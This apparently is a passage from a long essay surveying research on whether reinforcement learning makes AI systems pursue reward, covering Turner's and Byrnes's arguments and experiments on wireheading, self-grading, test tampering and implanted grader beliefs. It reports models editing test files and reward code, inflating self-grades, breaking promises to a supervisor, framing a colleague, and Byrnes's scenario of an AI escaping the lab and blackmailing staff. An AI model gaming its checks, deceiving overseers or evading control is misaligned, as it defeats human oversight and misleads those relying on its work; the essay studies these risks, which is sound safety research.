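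A larger reward for tampering doesn't make the policy try it sooner. If the reward were 1,000 instead of 10, the policy would still take a million episodes on average to sample tampering for the first time, because it doesn't choose actions by comparing their rewards. *Geodesic*, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects its later training, calls the general pattern "rich-get-richer dynamics". In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the solution a model learns can depend heavily on which strategies it happens to try first.

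Turner accepts that an early accident could do harm. If an AI accidentally presses the reward button while exploring, training will make it more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can predict what pressing it would do.

A large network is less well protected than the one-weight policy. Its behaviours share weights, so rewarding one of them can make others more likely. For example, a coding model that earns reward by hardcoding the answers to tests might become more likely to tamper by editing the program that runs the tests, even if it had never done so before. How much more likely is an empirical question that the one-weight calculation can't answer.

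### Agents that predict reward

The one-weight policy can discover tampering only by chance because it can't plan ahead. Suppose a robot has a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict the future entries in its log, and picks the plan with the highest predicted total. If its manual explains how to edit the log, the robot can tamper at the first opportunity. Researchers call such an agent model-based. They call algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO model-free because they don't need such a model to train a policy.

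In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free algorithms of this type. The forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes his admission that he should have said so at the start. A participant there argues that this limit leaves out most of what matters, because people use models of the world for at least some important decisions and so the essay's claim doesn't cover them. The participant doubts that it covers any other capable agent either.

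Turner concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks its actions by expected future reward, "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. But he knows of no real training process whose agents become more like AIXI as they improve. He expects conclusions about other model-based agents to be similar to those about model-free ones, and suspects that it matters how much of an agent's computation is search when it acts.

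The result of the search also depends on how the agent scores the futures it imagines, as it did for the paperclip agents. Many real systems use a learned estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to. This estimate could attach value to anything that tended to come before reward, including clean floors and high log entries. If the robot has never seen a forged log, its estimate for that case is an extrapolation and could be high or low. But if the estimate became a perfect predictor of future reward, forging the log would score higher than sweeping.

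This helps explain why the dispute about people is hard to settle. People plan, but most don't spend their lives pursuing whatever their brains reward most. Turner reads this as evidence that they value the things that led to reward in the past. It could equally mean that people predict reward badly, or that most ways of wireheading reduce a person's reward in the long run. Turner concedes that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, but the example is still awkward for his view that people mainly want the pizza.

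Even a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that pursues reward. Suppose a game has two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives nothing, and they swap from time to time without warning. A policy that can't remember its past rewards can't detect a swap. If it can remember which levers it pressed and what rewards it received, training will favour a policy that stays with a lever while it gives reward and switches after it stops. This policy will still follow the reward from one lever to the other after training ends and its weights are fixed. Researchers call this meta-learning, because a learning algorithm has produced a policy that also learns.

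A model-free algorithm can therefore train a policy that is not model-free, so Turner's limit on his claim is less clear than it seems. Still, the lever policy may use past rewards only as evidence about where to press. In the game, the policy never faces a choice between a forged reward and a real one, so its behavior doesn't show which it would take.

### Language models that already know about reward

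The strongest challenge to the 2022 essay comes from how companies now build AI systems. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including textbooks on reinforcement learning and arguments about whether AI systems want reward.

Turner had considered the worry that an agent might begin by thinking that putting trash away will lead to reward, and that training would then strengthen this thought. He replied that an agent working in a blue room might equally think that putting trash away will lead to blue walls, and asked why anyone would expect either thought. His reply is reasonable for a robot that starts with random weights, but not for a language model, which has read far more about AI systems seeking reward than about AI systems seeking blue walls. Turner now says that he didn't understand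 this in 2022, and that training on people's ratings "may well reinforce such thoughts".

In a follow-up essay, online by December 2025, Turner withdrew the argument behind his reply. He had reasoned that reward would have to become a system's main goal early in training, before other goals took hold, and that the system wouldn't yet know what reward was. He still thinks this fits people, who come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model learns about reward first, so there is no early period in which it can only learn to care about other things.

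He gives three reasons for thinking reward optimization is more likely than he thought in 2022. First, language models know the concept of reward, so his own account of training implies that reinforcement can strengthen any tendency to pursue it. Second, they may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and may act it out once they think of themselves as smart AIs. Third, it now looks easy to make a model prioritise reward on purpose. A developer could tell it to, or could give it that instruction while it produces training examples and then leave the instruction out when training on them.

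In terms of the one-weight policy, pretraining can move a model from the first row of the table to the second. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and thinking about reward is very different from forging it. But the exploration argument depended on a tiny starting probability, and there's no longer a general reason to assume one.

Varied training may favour reasoning about reward even when such reasoning is very unlikely at the start. *Physics of RL* (Meinke, 2026) uses a toy model to study when training favours this reasoning over habits that score well without it. In the model, more diverse training can offset a lower starting probability of such reasoning. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying diversity by a roughly constant factor.

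Variety might have this effect because some habits are useful on more tasks than others. If 10,000 episodes are divided equally among 100 kinds of task, a habit useful only for sweeping floors can come up in 100 of them, but working out what the grader will look for could help in all 10,000. Turner himself raised this possibility in 2022, using the example of an agent that has to solve mazes and write sonnets. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that what the model learns about reward on one task must transfer to the others. The comment also suggests that thinking explicitly about reward could become dominant even if it works badly at first, because it improves faster with practice. Meinke presents the effect of diversity as a hypothesis, and a toy model can't establish that it occurs in real training.

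### What would prove Turner wrong

Turner still predicts that training by reinforcement will not "spontaneously" produce a reward optimizer. He defines a reward optimizer as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward with the task undone to completing the task without reward. A cleaning robot would qualify if it preferred a dirty floor and a logged reward of 100 to a clean floor and a logged reward of 0. A reward optimizer needn't represent reward explicitly.

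He has turned this into two predictions with stated conditions. To refute the first, somebody would have to publish a credible result about a system trained by reinforcement that meets all of the following:

- Given a clear choice, it picks more reward without the task over the task without more reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
- It learned this in standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.
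- It tries to influence the signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward, and doesn't merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

The second prediction is about where the behaviour came from. To refute it, a result would have to meet all the conditions above and also rule out that the model was imitating stories about misbehaving AI. Researchers could rule out imitation by reproducing the behaviour in a model that had read nothing about AI, by reliably removing the stereotype of misbehaving AI from a model and finding that the behaviour remained, or by showing through credible analysis that the training dynamics alone produced it.

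These conditions are useful because they keep specification gaming out of the dispute. Turner thinks nearly everything people call reward hacking in language models is specification gaming. He supports his position with an Anthropic experiment in which a model changed its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He doesn't treat a model's written remarks about wanting reward as proof either way, because they could mean several things.

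But Turner's first prediction is much narrower than his definition of a reward optimizer. A system that reliably chose reward over the task but never tampered with the reward signal would fit the definition, yet it would not refute the prediction. Neither would a system that forged its score in 40% of cases, though its owner would have good reason to stop using it. The prediction also doesn't cover a model that cares what the grader thinks but doesn't tamper with the grader, such as the versions of o3 that, according to OpenAI, increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Both of Turner's predictions could come true even if many AI systems had goals that concern their graders.

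### Byrnes's argument about getting caught

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the brain, expects something close to that world. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses reward functions that depend only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the world around it. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" and counts almost every reward function in the research literature among them. He objects that, under such a function, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying.

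Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 1, a lie that the grader catches scores −10, and a lie that it misses scores 3, and that the grader catches nine lies in ten. A policy that can't tell which lies will get through loses 8.7 points per lie on average, and learns to be honest. But the policy's probability of lying, π(a|s), depends on the situation s. If the policy can recognise the situations in which the grader misses lies, training will make lying more likely in those and less likely everywhere else, and the model will appear to its developers to hardly ever lie.

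Byrnes expects the resulting motive to be "follow the rules unless I can get away with breaking them". One objection is that training would favour the simpler motive of following the rules. He answers that existing systems already learn exceptions when these increase reward. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

He also doubts that developers could fix the problem with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that let them catch and penalise an AI. Byrnes thinks the AI would learn to recognise the traps but would still like the idea of breaking rules undetected. Similarly, a prisoner punished for several escape attempts still wants to escape, and he'll leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the gate.

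The analogy assumes part of what it needs to show, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anybody punished him. An AI at the start of training may have no such wish. Byrnes answers that no grader catches everything, so the AI will learn from experience that undetected rule-breaking leads to reward. That is plausible, and it avoids Turner's exploration argument, since small undetected violations are much easier to stumble on than a way into the reward log. But whether many small violations would produce a general wish to evade control depends on how the policy generalises. Byrnes originally put more weight on the idea that an AI would move gradually from one to the other, but he has since played this down and doesn't regard it as decisive. He also says that his basic argument isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best possible policy.

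Byrnes's conclusion is mainly about scheming, by which he means pretending to be docile while looking for chances to do serious harm. An AI that smuggled a copy of itself out of the lab could use the copy to advance almost any goal. The copy could hire ghostwriters if the AI wants to write a great scientific paper, or blackmail the staff into setting the reward to its maximum if the AI wants to wirehead. The argument doesn't require the AI to want reward, but Byrnes expects it to care more about impressing the people who grade the paper than about writing a good one. The refusal argument gives no protection against an AI like that, because fooling or corrupting the graders would achieve what it wants.

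Byrnes writes mostly about future AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does, by planning with a model and learning from reward. He thinks people are a poor guide to how such an AI would turn out, because some human drives, such as those behind friendship and following norms, seem to him to depend on what a person thinks as well as what they do. If he's right, Turner's example of people who care about dogs may be weak evidence about a machine whose reward depends only on its behaviour. Byrnes admits he hasn't fully explained how his argument fails for rewards that also depend on thoughts.

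He extends the argument to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he didn't think was true in 2025. He says that training on human ratings makes a model more polite but not more capable, and that developers limit how far it can change the model. He is more worried about training on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests. Models trained this way have often lied and cheated, and he expects more of this training to dilute whatever good behaviour they learned from human text.

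## Experiments that let a model control or alter its own score

The equation for training by reward doesn't determine whether a robot will want clean floors, the grader's approval or neither. To find out what training produces, researchers have trained agents and then changed their surroundings, or given them a way to set their own scores.

### The agent that ignored the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always sat next to the wall at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

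The researchers also let the agent pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it was heading right rather than towards the wall. PPO, the algorithm they used, trains a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and it gave a higher value to a position beside the wall than to one beyond it. So even the critic had learned to respond to something that merely used to come before reward.

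*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the main result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that crosses the level often bumps into the coin by accident, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

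This supports Turner's view that reward isn't the default goal, because the agent keeps running right when that no longer earns reward. If it has a goal, the goal is about the world, but it's the wrong one. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. But the CoinRun agent had no way to change its score, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it would have refused to.

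### Agents that can reach the scoring mechanism

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a working version of the delusion box. An agent walks around a garden watering tomatoes, and its reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If it steps onto a square with a bucket, all of them look watered, so an agent that maximises observed reward should stay there permanently.

*REALab* (2020) describes a 3D simulation in which the agent receives feedback through objects called registers, which it can move. An agent trained on ordinary reward went straight to the registers and carried them off, ignoring the apples its designers wanted it to collect.

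*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy in the same simulation. Suppose a supervisor gives the cleaning robot 1 point for sweeping and 0 for pressing a button, but each press adds 10 to the score the supervisor sends. In ordinary training, sweeping earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so the robot learns to press. With decoupled approval, the robot picks two actions independently. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the algorithm updates only the action the robot asked about. If the robot presses with probability *p*, the average score is 1 + 10*p* when it asks about sweeping and 10*p* when it asks about pressing, so sweeping scores one point higher however often the robot presses.

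In the notation of the training equation, with *k* for the action the robot asks about, δ for the supervisor's honest score and *c* for the boost from tampering,

E[(δ(s,k) + c)∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k)∇log π(k|s)]

The boost from tampering cancels out on average because it doesn't depend on *k*, and the gradient ∇log π(k|s) averages to zero when *k* is sampled from the policy. In the experiments, the standard agents tampered, while the decoupled ones left the registers alone and still did their tasks well. The proof requires tampering to raise all scores by the same amount, so it would fail for a button that raised only the score for pressing buttons.

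The decoupled agents had the same opportunity to tamper as the others, and no rivals were displacing them. But they didn't need a world-directed goal to avoid tampering, because their training never credited tampering with the reward it produced. An agent that leaves its reward alone may therefore care about the task, or it may never have learned to tamper.

### Models that grade their own answers

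Africa and Ting gave language models direct control over the reward. Their lemma, that an agent maximising its observed reward does better to manipulate it than to work, has a short proof. Let the discount factor γ, which is below 1, set how much each later reward counts. Manipulating earns the maximum of 1 at every step, which adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). One step of honest work followed by manipulation earns at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), where *r*, which is below 1, is the most that honest work yields on average. The advantage of manipulating is therefore at least

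1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r > 0

In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model writes an answer and then grades it between 0 and 1. If the grade is the reward, awarding full marks is the manipulating action. The lemma predicts the grade but not the answer, because full marks earn the same reward whether the answer is brilliant or nonsense. The model therefore has no reward incentive to do the task well, though it won't necessarily give up on the task.

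The researchers trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE. The models had to label film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news stories in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions, with the following results on summarization:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Result on summaries |
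|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | An external score | Self-grades about 0.55 above accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The self-grade | Reward about 0.95 and accuracy about 0.05; self-grades about 0.92 above accuracy |

The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is the most informative, because the prompts are identical and only the source of the reward differs. The models overrated their summaries even when their grades had no effect on the reward. When they controlled the reward, they inflated their grades by about 0.37 more. On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 under Selfgrade and close to zero or negative under Honest.

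Africa and Ting measured the accuracy of summaries with ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, so a score of 0.05 doesn't mean that one summary in twenty was right. Even the models rewarded for this score reached only about 0.20. Still, a fall from 0.20 to 0.05 suggests that the self-graded summaries got worse.

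Africa and Ting suspect that inflation was worst on summaries because the quality of a summary is ambiguous. A simpler explanation, suggested by their lemma, is that the model had more to gain from manipulating its score on summaries. The advantage of manipulating is at least 1 − *r*, where *r* is the reward for honest work. That's about 0.80 if honest summaries earn about 0.20, and it would be much smaller on a task the model nearly always gets right. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the ambiguous task also had the lowest scores.

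Mistral-7B inflated its grades on arithmetic too, but it still got 75% of the answers right. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks. In a forum post about the paper, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the researchers call wireheading "the correct solution" to the problem they set the models. A commenter noticed that Llama's arithmetic seemed to improve at the end of training and asked what would happen in a longer run. The reply was that the error bands were wide and nobody had checked. The researchers also hadn't tried the experiment on a much larger model that reasons before answering.

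### Why full marks don't reveal a desire for reward

The training equation would produce the same high grades in a model with no information about what its reward was, so the grades don't show that Llama was pursuing a high reward. High grades bring above-average rewards and so become more likely, until the model gives itself full marks every time. The reward then no longer differs from the average, and learning more or less stops. The model may have learned that the grade is its reward, or it may have learned only a habit of ending its answers with full marks.

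Other self-training experiments show that a model can wirehead with little understanding. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes models that never wrote a grade but earned reward when an answer matched the majority of their own answers to the same question. With enough training, the reward jumped and accuracy on new questions collapsed. The models produced essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is wireheading by the usual definition, since the reward was high and the models no longer did the task, but it would be odd to explain the random text by saying that the models had a plan.

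In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator, in this case the model itself, answered "Yes" to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but much later in training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Including correct answers in the evaluator's instructions for 1% of the prompts prevented this drop. As with the randomly placed coins, a small number of cases in which the shortcut failed had a large effect. But a developer who included such cases couldn't infer from the model's continued accuracy that it cared about the solutions.

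### Models that nobody rewards for tampering

In an earlier experiment, *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that invited progressively worse gaming, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code for its own reward. The model altered the code in only 8 of about 33,000 trials, a result Turner cites in support of his view.

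The result suggests that a model can learn to game its tasks without becoming inclined to rewrite its reward. However, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that training didn't use the files the models altered. The experiment therefore measured how often a model tampers before training reinforces tampering. In the invented one-weight policy, which starts to favour tampering once it has tried it by chance, a starting rate of one in 4,000 would make tampering about as likely as work within 7,000 episodes. A rate that low is therefore reassuring only if training never rewards the rare attempts.

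In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found a far higher rate. They asked language-model agents to improve small machine-learning systems, such as one that classifies images, and left the program that calculated the results where the agents could edit it. The prompt asked for a better result and didn't mention tampering. The agents tried to change the evaluation in half of the episodes, and the reported results tended to exceed the true ones. Scoring the work with a protected copy of the program necessarily reduced successful tampering to zero.

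The difference between this 50% and Anthropic's one in 4,000 doesn't show that models have become much more likely to tamper. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the main evaluation file as an attempt, and one of their two models, TinyLlama, is so small that it may not have understood what it was editing. They also split the episodes evenly between two versions of the agent, so a rate of exactly half could mean that one version edited the file every time and the other never did. Because they didn't train the agents, the study measures what these agents did when they had access, not what reward would have taught them.

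*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests four language models in a text version of the tomato garden, and its results call for similar caution. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26, but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The researchers consider this gap consistent with exploiting the bucket. But standing on the bucket throughout would have earned an observed reward of about 55, so GPT-5-mini either wireheaded poorly or wasn't trying to wirehead. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but didn't explain the reward. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both measures.

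Another of their games shows that good behaviour can be misleading. A model walked onto the square marked "I", for interruption, because it mistook the square for an item to collect, which made it seem willing to let people switch it off. When the game shut it down, the model concluded that it had picked up the item.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reward on other games from the set. Training raised the observed reward but didn't improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. They attribute this to a lack of exploration. The models were competent enough to find a strategy that earned reward, and settled on it before they discovered the safer one. This complicates Turner's argument that a policy may never wirehead because it never tries to, since a model that stumbles on the exploit first may never try the honest behaviour.

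### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether learned cheating spreads to other behaviour. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that learned to exploit flaws in Anthropic's coding tasks went on to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding. Golechha and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then repeated the experiment on four open models.

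The researchers chose programming problems so hard that one of Anthropic's models solved only about 5% of them, and left three ways to make the tests report success without a correct solution. These exploits interfere with the checking itself, so they are closer to reward tampering than to ordinary gaming. In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the prompt omitted the flaws, and the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. Two of the four models then learned to cheat.

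The cheating spread to other misbehaviour less consistently than it had at Anthropic. The models that learned from documents misbehaved at average rates of between 5.7% and 12.8% across the tests. Much of this came from one test, which measured whether the model would frame a colleague. One model did so 65% of the time, but its rates on the other listed tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. Even that model's results are hard to interpret, because a comparison model given the same training without the flaws also drifted towards misbehaviour. In two of the four models, reading the documents increased misbehaviour before training by reward began. Golechha and colleagues say that MacDiarmid's team saw no such increase.

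Training did not reward these models for framing a colleague, and a model that only wanted reward would have no obvious reason to do it. The spread of misbehavior fits better with the idea that training strengthened something broader, such as a readiness to break rules or the model's picture of itself as an AI that breaks them, which is worrying but is not wireheading.

A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of its goal. Golechha and colleagues sometimes penalized a model for drifting too far from its original version. When the penalty was high, one model cheated while writing as though it were solving the problem honestly.

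These experiments also didn't force models to choose between the reward and the task, as a test of Turner's prediction about reward optimizers requires. Africa and Ting's models could answer well and still give themselves full marks, as Mistral did in arithmetic, and the coding models faced problems they mostly couldn't solve. One way to distinguish a habit from a desire for reward would be to tell Llama, after training, that low grades now earn the reward. A model that had only learned to write full marks would probably keep writing them, while one that wanted reward and believed the message would start giving itself low grades.

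## Experiments that change what a model believes its grader rewards

Telling a model that low grades now earn the reward is a good test only if the model believes it, and a capable model may not. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that read in its prompt about a conflict between users and graders, and sided with the users because it thought the graders would reward that. Another model thought a stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Both models' actions look loyal to people, but the first model was trying to please a grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, therefore changed models' beliefs through further training instead of the prompt.

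### Serving the owner or the inspector

Suppose one cleaning robot wants to please its owner and another wants to please an inspector who scores the floors. The robots do the same work as long as both people only want clean floors, but they would act differently if the inspector liked lemon polish and the owner hated it. The CoinRun researchers created this kind of conflict by moving the coin away from the wall. A language model's grader usually isn't visible in the task, so researchers can't move it as they moved the coin, but they can change what the model believes the grader rewards.

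Højmark and colleagues first describe an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to code with double quotes. A language model breaks the description into facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then train the model they are studying to predict this text, much as it did with real documents in pretraining. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how an AI system responds, because a model that read about other AIs using double quotes might copy them.

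The implanted beliefs mostly concern three choices in Python code: whether to build a list in one line or with a loop, whether to use double or single quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. The researchers chose these because they are matters of taste, so a model whose only goal is working code has little reason to change its quotation marks when it learns which kind the grader rewards.

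### Why one false belief wasn't enough

At first, the researchers changed one belief at a time. When they tried this on models trained to please a particular party, each model changed its style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read about a fictional EU regulation that required one-line lists. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote one-line lists. Similarly, a robot that learns that the inspector likes lemon polish may conclude that the owner would like it too. In a shorter account on OpenAI's research blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that the documents might just make one-line lists come to mind more easily.

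The researchers addressed this by training two copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes. The other learns the reverse, from the same amount of text. The first copy will use double quotes more often than the second if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows users. If the model uses double quotes out of habit, the copies won't differ.

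The researchers measure the difference in log-odds. Let *R*₁ be the share of answers with double quotes from the copy whose grader prefers them, and *R*₂ the share from the other copy. Then

gap = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)]

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Percentage points would understate some large changes, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. For example, a rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 45% to 54% are both nine points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by only about 1.4.

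### Models with known loyalties

The researchers tested whether the gap reveals whom a model serves by making three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One was meant to be loyal to users, one to the grader and one to OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they gave the model tasks in which satisfying each party required something different, told it to satisfy one of them, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that party were its own aim, and trained it on the result.

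On short Python problems, the method identified all three loyalties. The grader-loyal model, for example, wrote one-line lists 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users wanted loops than when those preferences were reversed. On three other kinds of task, the method still identified the grader-loyal and leadership-loyal models, but the user-loyal model's results slightly favored the grader.

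The researchers blame this on how they trained the user-loyal model. Ordinary gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the extra training moved it towards users on all four kinds of task, but not far enough. That's plausible, but the same thing would happen if the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the ones about users, and Højmark and colleagues concede that differences between the documents could favour one party. A single gap is therefore weak evidence about whom a model serves. Comparing the gap across two versions of a model is more reliable, because both versions read the same documents.

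### A promise to a supervisor

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They came from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities and included no safety training.

In one test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish some code. It can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool, so it can't finish the code without breaking its promise. The documents for this test covered honesty instead of coding style. One copy of the model learned from them that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

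| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Swapping the beliefs multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint but only by about two in the early one. In the late checkpoint, the odds are 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, in one copy and 0.09/0.91, or about 0.10, in the other. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.90 and −2.31, which differ by 4.2. In the early checkpoint, the log odds are −0.41 and −1.15, which differ by 0.75.

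The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Learning that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty made almost no difference as long as it believed that the grader wanted the job done. The early checkpoint broke far fewer promises after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty makes a model more honest, whoever is supposed to want it. This may have contributed to the low figure of 9%, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between the copies, since both read about honesty.

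In one transcript, the late checkpoint restated that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that a grader running tests on the code would fail an unfinished program, wrote "This is explicit deception", and broke its promise anyway. The researchers say they chose striking transcripts. But in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, beliefs about the grader again changed the early checkpoint's behavior a little and the late checkpoint's a lot.

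### Loyalty or memory?

Højmark and colleagues also measured coding style on 14 kinds of task, ten of which involved a conflict such as whether to disable a safety monitor. They fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint to cover every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law (the control). Averaged over the 14 tasks, the grader's lead over each of the other three grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was uneven across tasks. On a set of ethical dilemmas, for example, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the grader's lead over users had grown.

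The small changes among the rivals suggest that later checkpoints weren't just becoming more obedient to whatever the documents described. But these changes don't rule out that later checkpoints remembered the documents more often. Suppose a model always follows the grader when it remembers the documents, behaves as usual when it doesn't, and has no preference between users and the leadership. The two copies will differ by 5 points if it remembers the documents in 5% of its answers and by 50 points if it remembers them in half, while the gap between users and the leadership stays at zero. If its memory improved during training, the grader's lead would grow without any change in the model's loyalty.

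All four checkpoints could answer direct questions about what the grader liked, but later ones did bring up the documents more often. Among the longest stretches of reasoning on the ten added tasks, the share that mentioned the implanted preferences rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues accept that this explains part of the trend. When they counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the grader's lead still very probably grew. However, this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each added task, so a real rise in loyalty is likely, but its size is uncertain.

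The comparison between the grader and the leadership is also weaker when the model recalls only one side's preference. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference for single quotes but not the leadership's preference for double quotes. It used single quotes, but it could hardly have been choosing the grader over the leadership. Coding may also remind a model of graders more than of executives. The researchers suggest testing this by pitting the grader's preference against Python's official style guide, but they haven't yet done so.

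### Training a model to cheat

The grader's influence also grew in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks where they could tamper with the tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the unmodified originals the same documents about coding style. On short Python problems, the average gap between the copies in their use of one-line lists rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

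The documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only a habit of editing tests would have no reason to change how it builds lists when told what a grader likes, so these models seem to have learned something broader. Golechha and colleagues found that cheating sometimes spread to framing a colleague, which doesn't obviously earn reward. Here it spread to following the grader's taste, as we would expect if the models were interested in reward.

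The 33- and 86-point gaps come from one style choice on one kind of task. Across all three choices and four kinds of task, the gap was generally larger in the models that cheated, though Kimi K2.5's results on the promise task were unclear. Reading the documents also seems to have weakened the cheating. Afterwards, the gpt-oss-120b cheater edited the test file only 2% of the time, no more than the original model. It still got an impossible test to pass 39% of the time, versus 16% for the original, mostly by writing code that treated the test's input as a special case.

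### How well false beliefs take hold

All of these measurements come from fine-tuned copies, but the conclusions are about the models before fine-tuning. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post by the same team, describes how implanting a belief can have unintended effects. To see whether Kimi K2.5 would underperform on purpose, the researchers tried to teach it that scoring too well on a test would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model sometimes concluded that the removal had already happened, and did badly because it thought it was no longer able to do well.

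Fine-tuning can also undo safety training. This could affect the results for gpt-oss-120b, but not those for the o3 checkpoints, which had no safety training. Models are also less likely to recall the documents during long or difficult tasks. If a model ignores the grader on such a task, it may be putting its user's request first, or it may have failed to recall the documents. Most of the tasks in these experiments were short, and the trend comes from a single training run.

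*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it suggests that a model may absorb a claim without the claim affecting how it generalises. The study trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to cheat. But the study mixed in ordinary text and marked the invented documents with a tag. Højmark and colleagues left out both steps because these make a model less likely to recall the belief. The study also tested whether a belief could prevent a change during later training, not whether it affects current behaviour.

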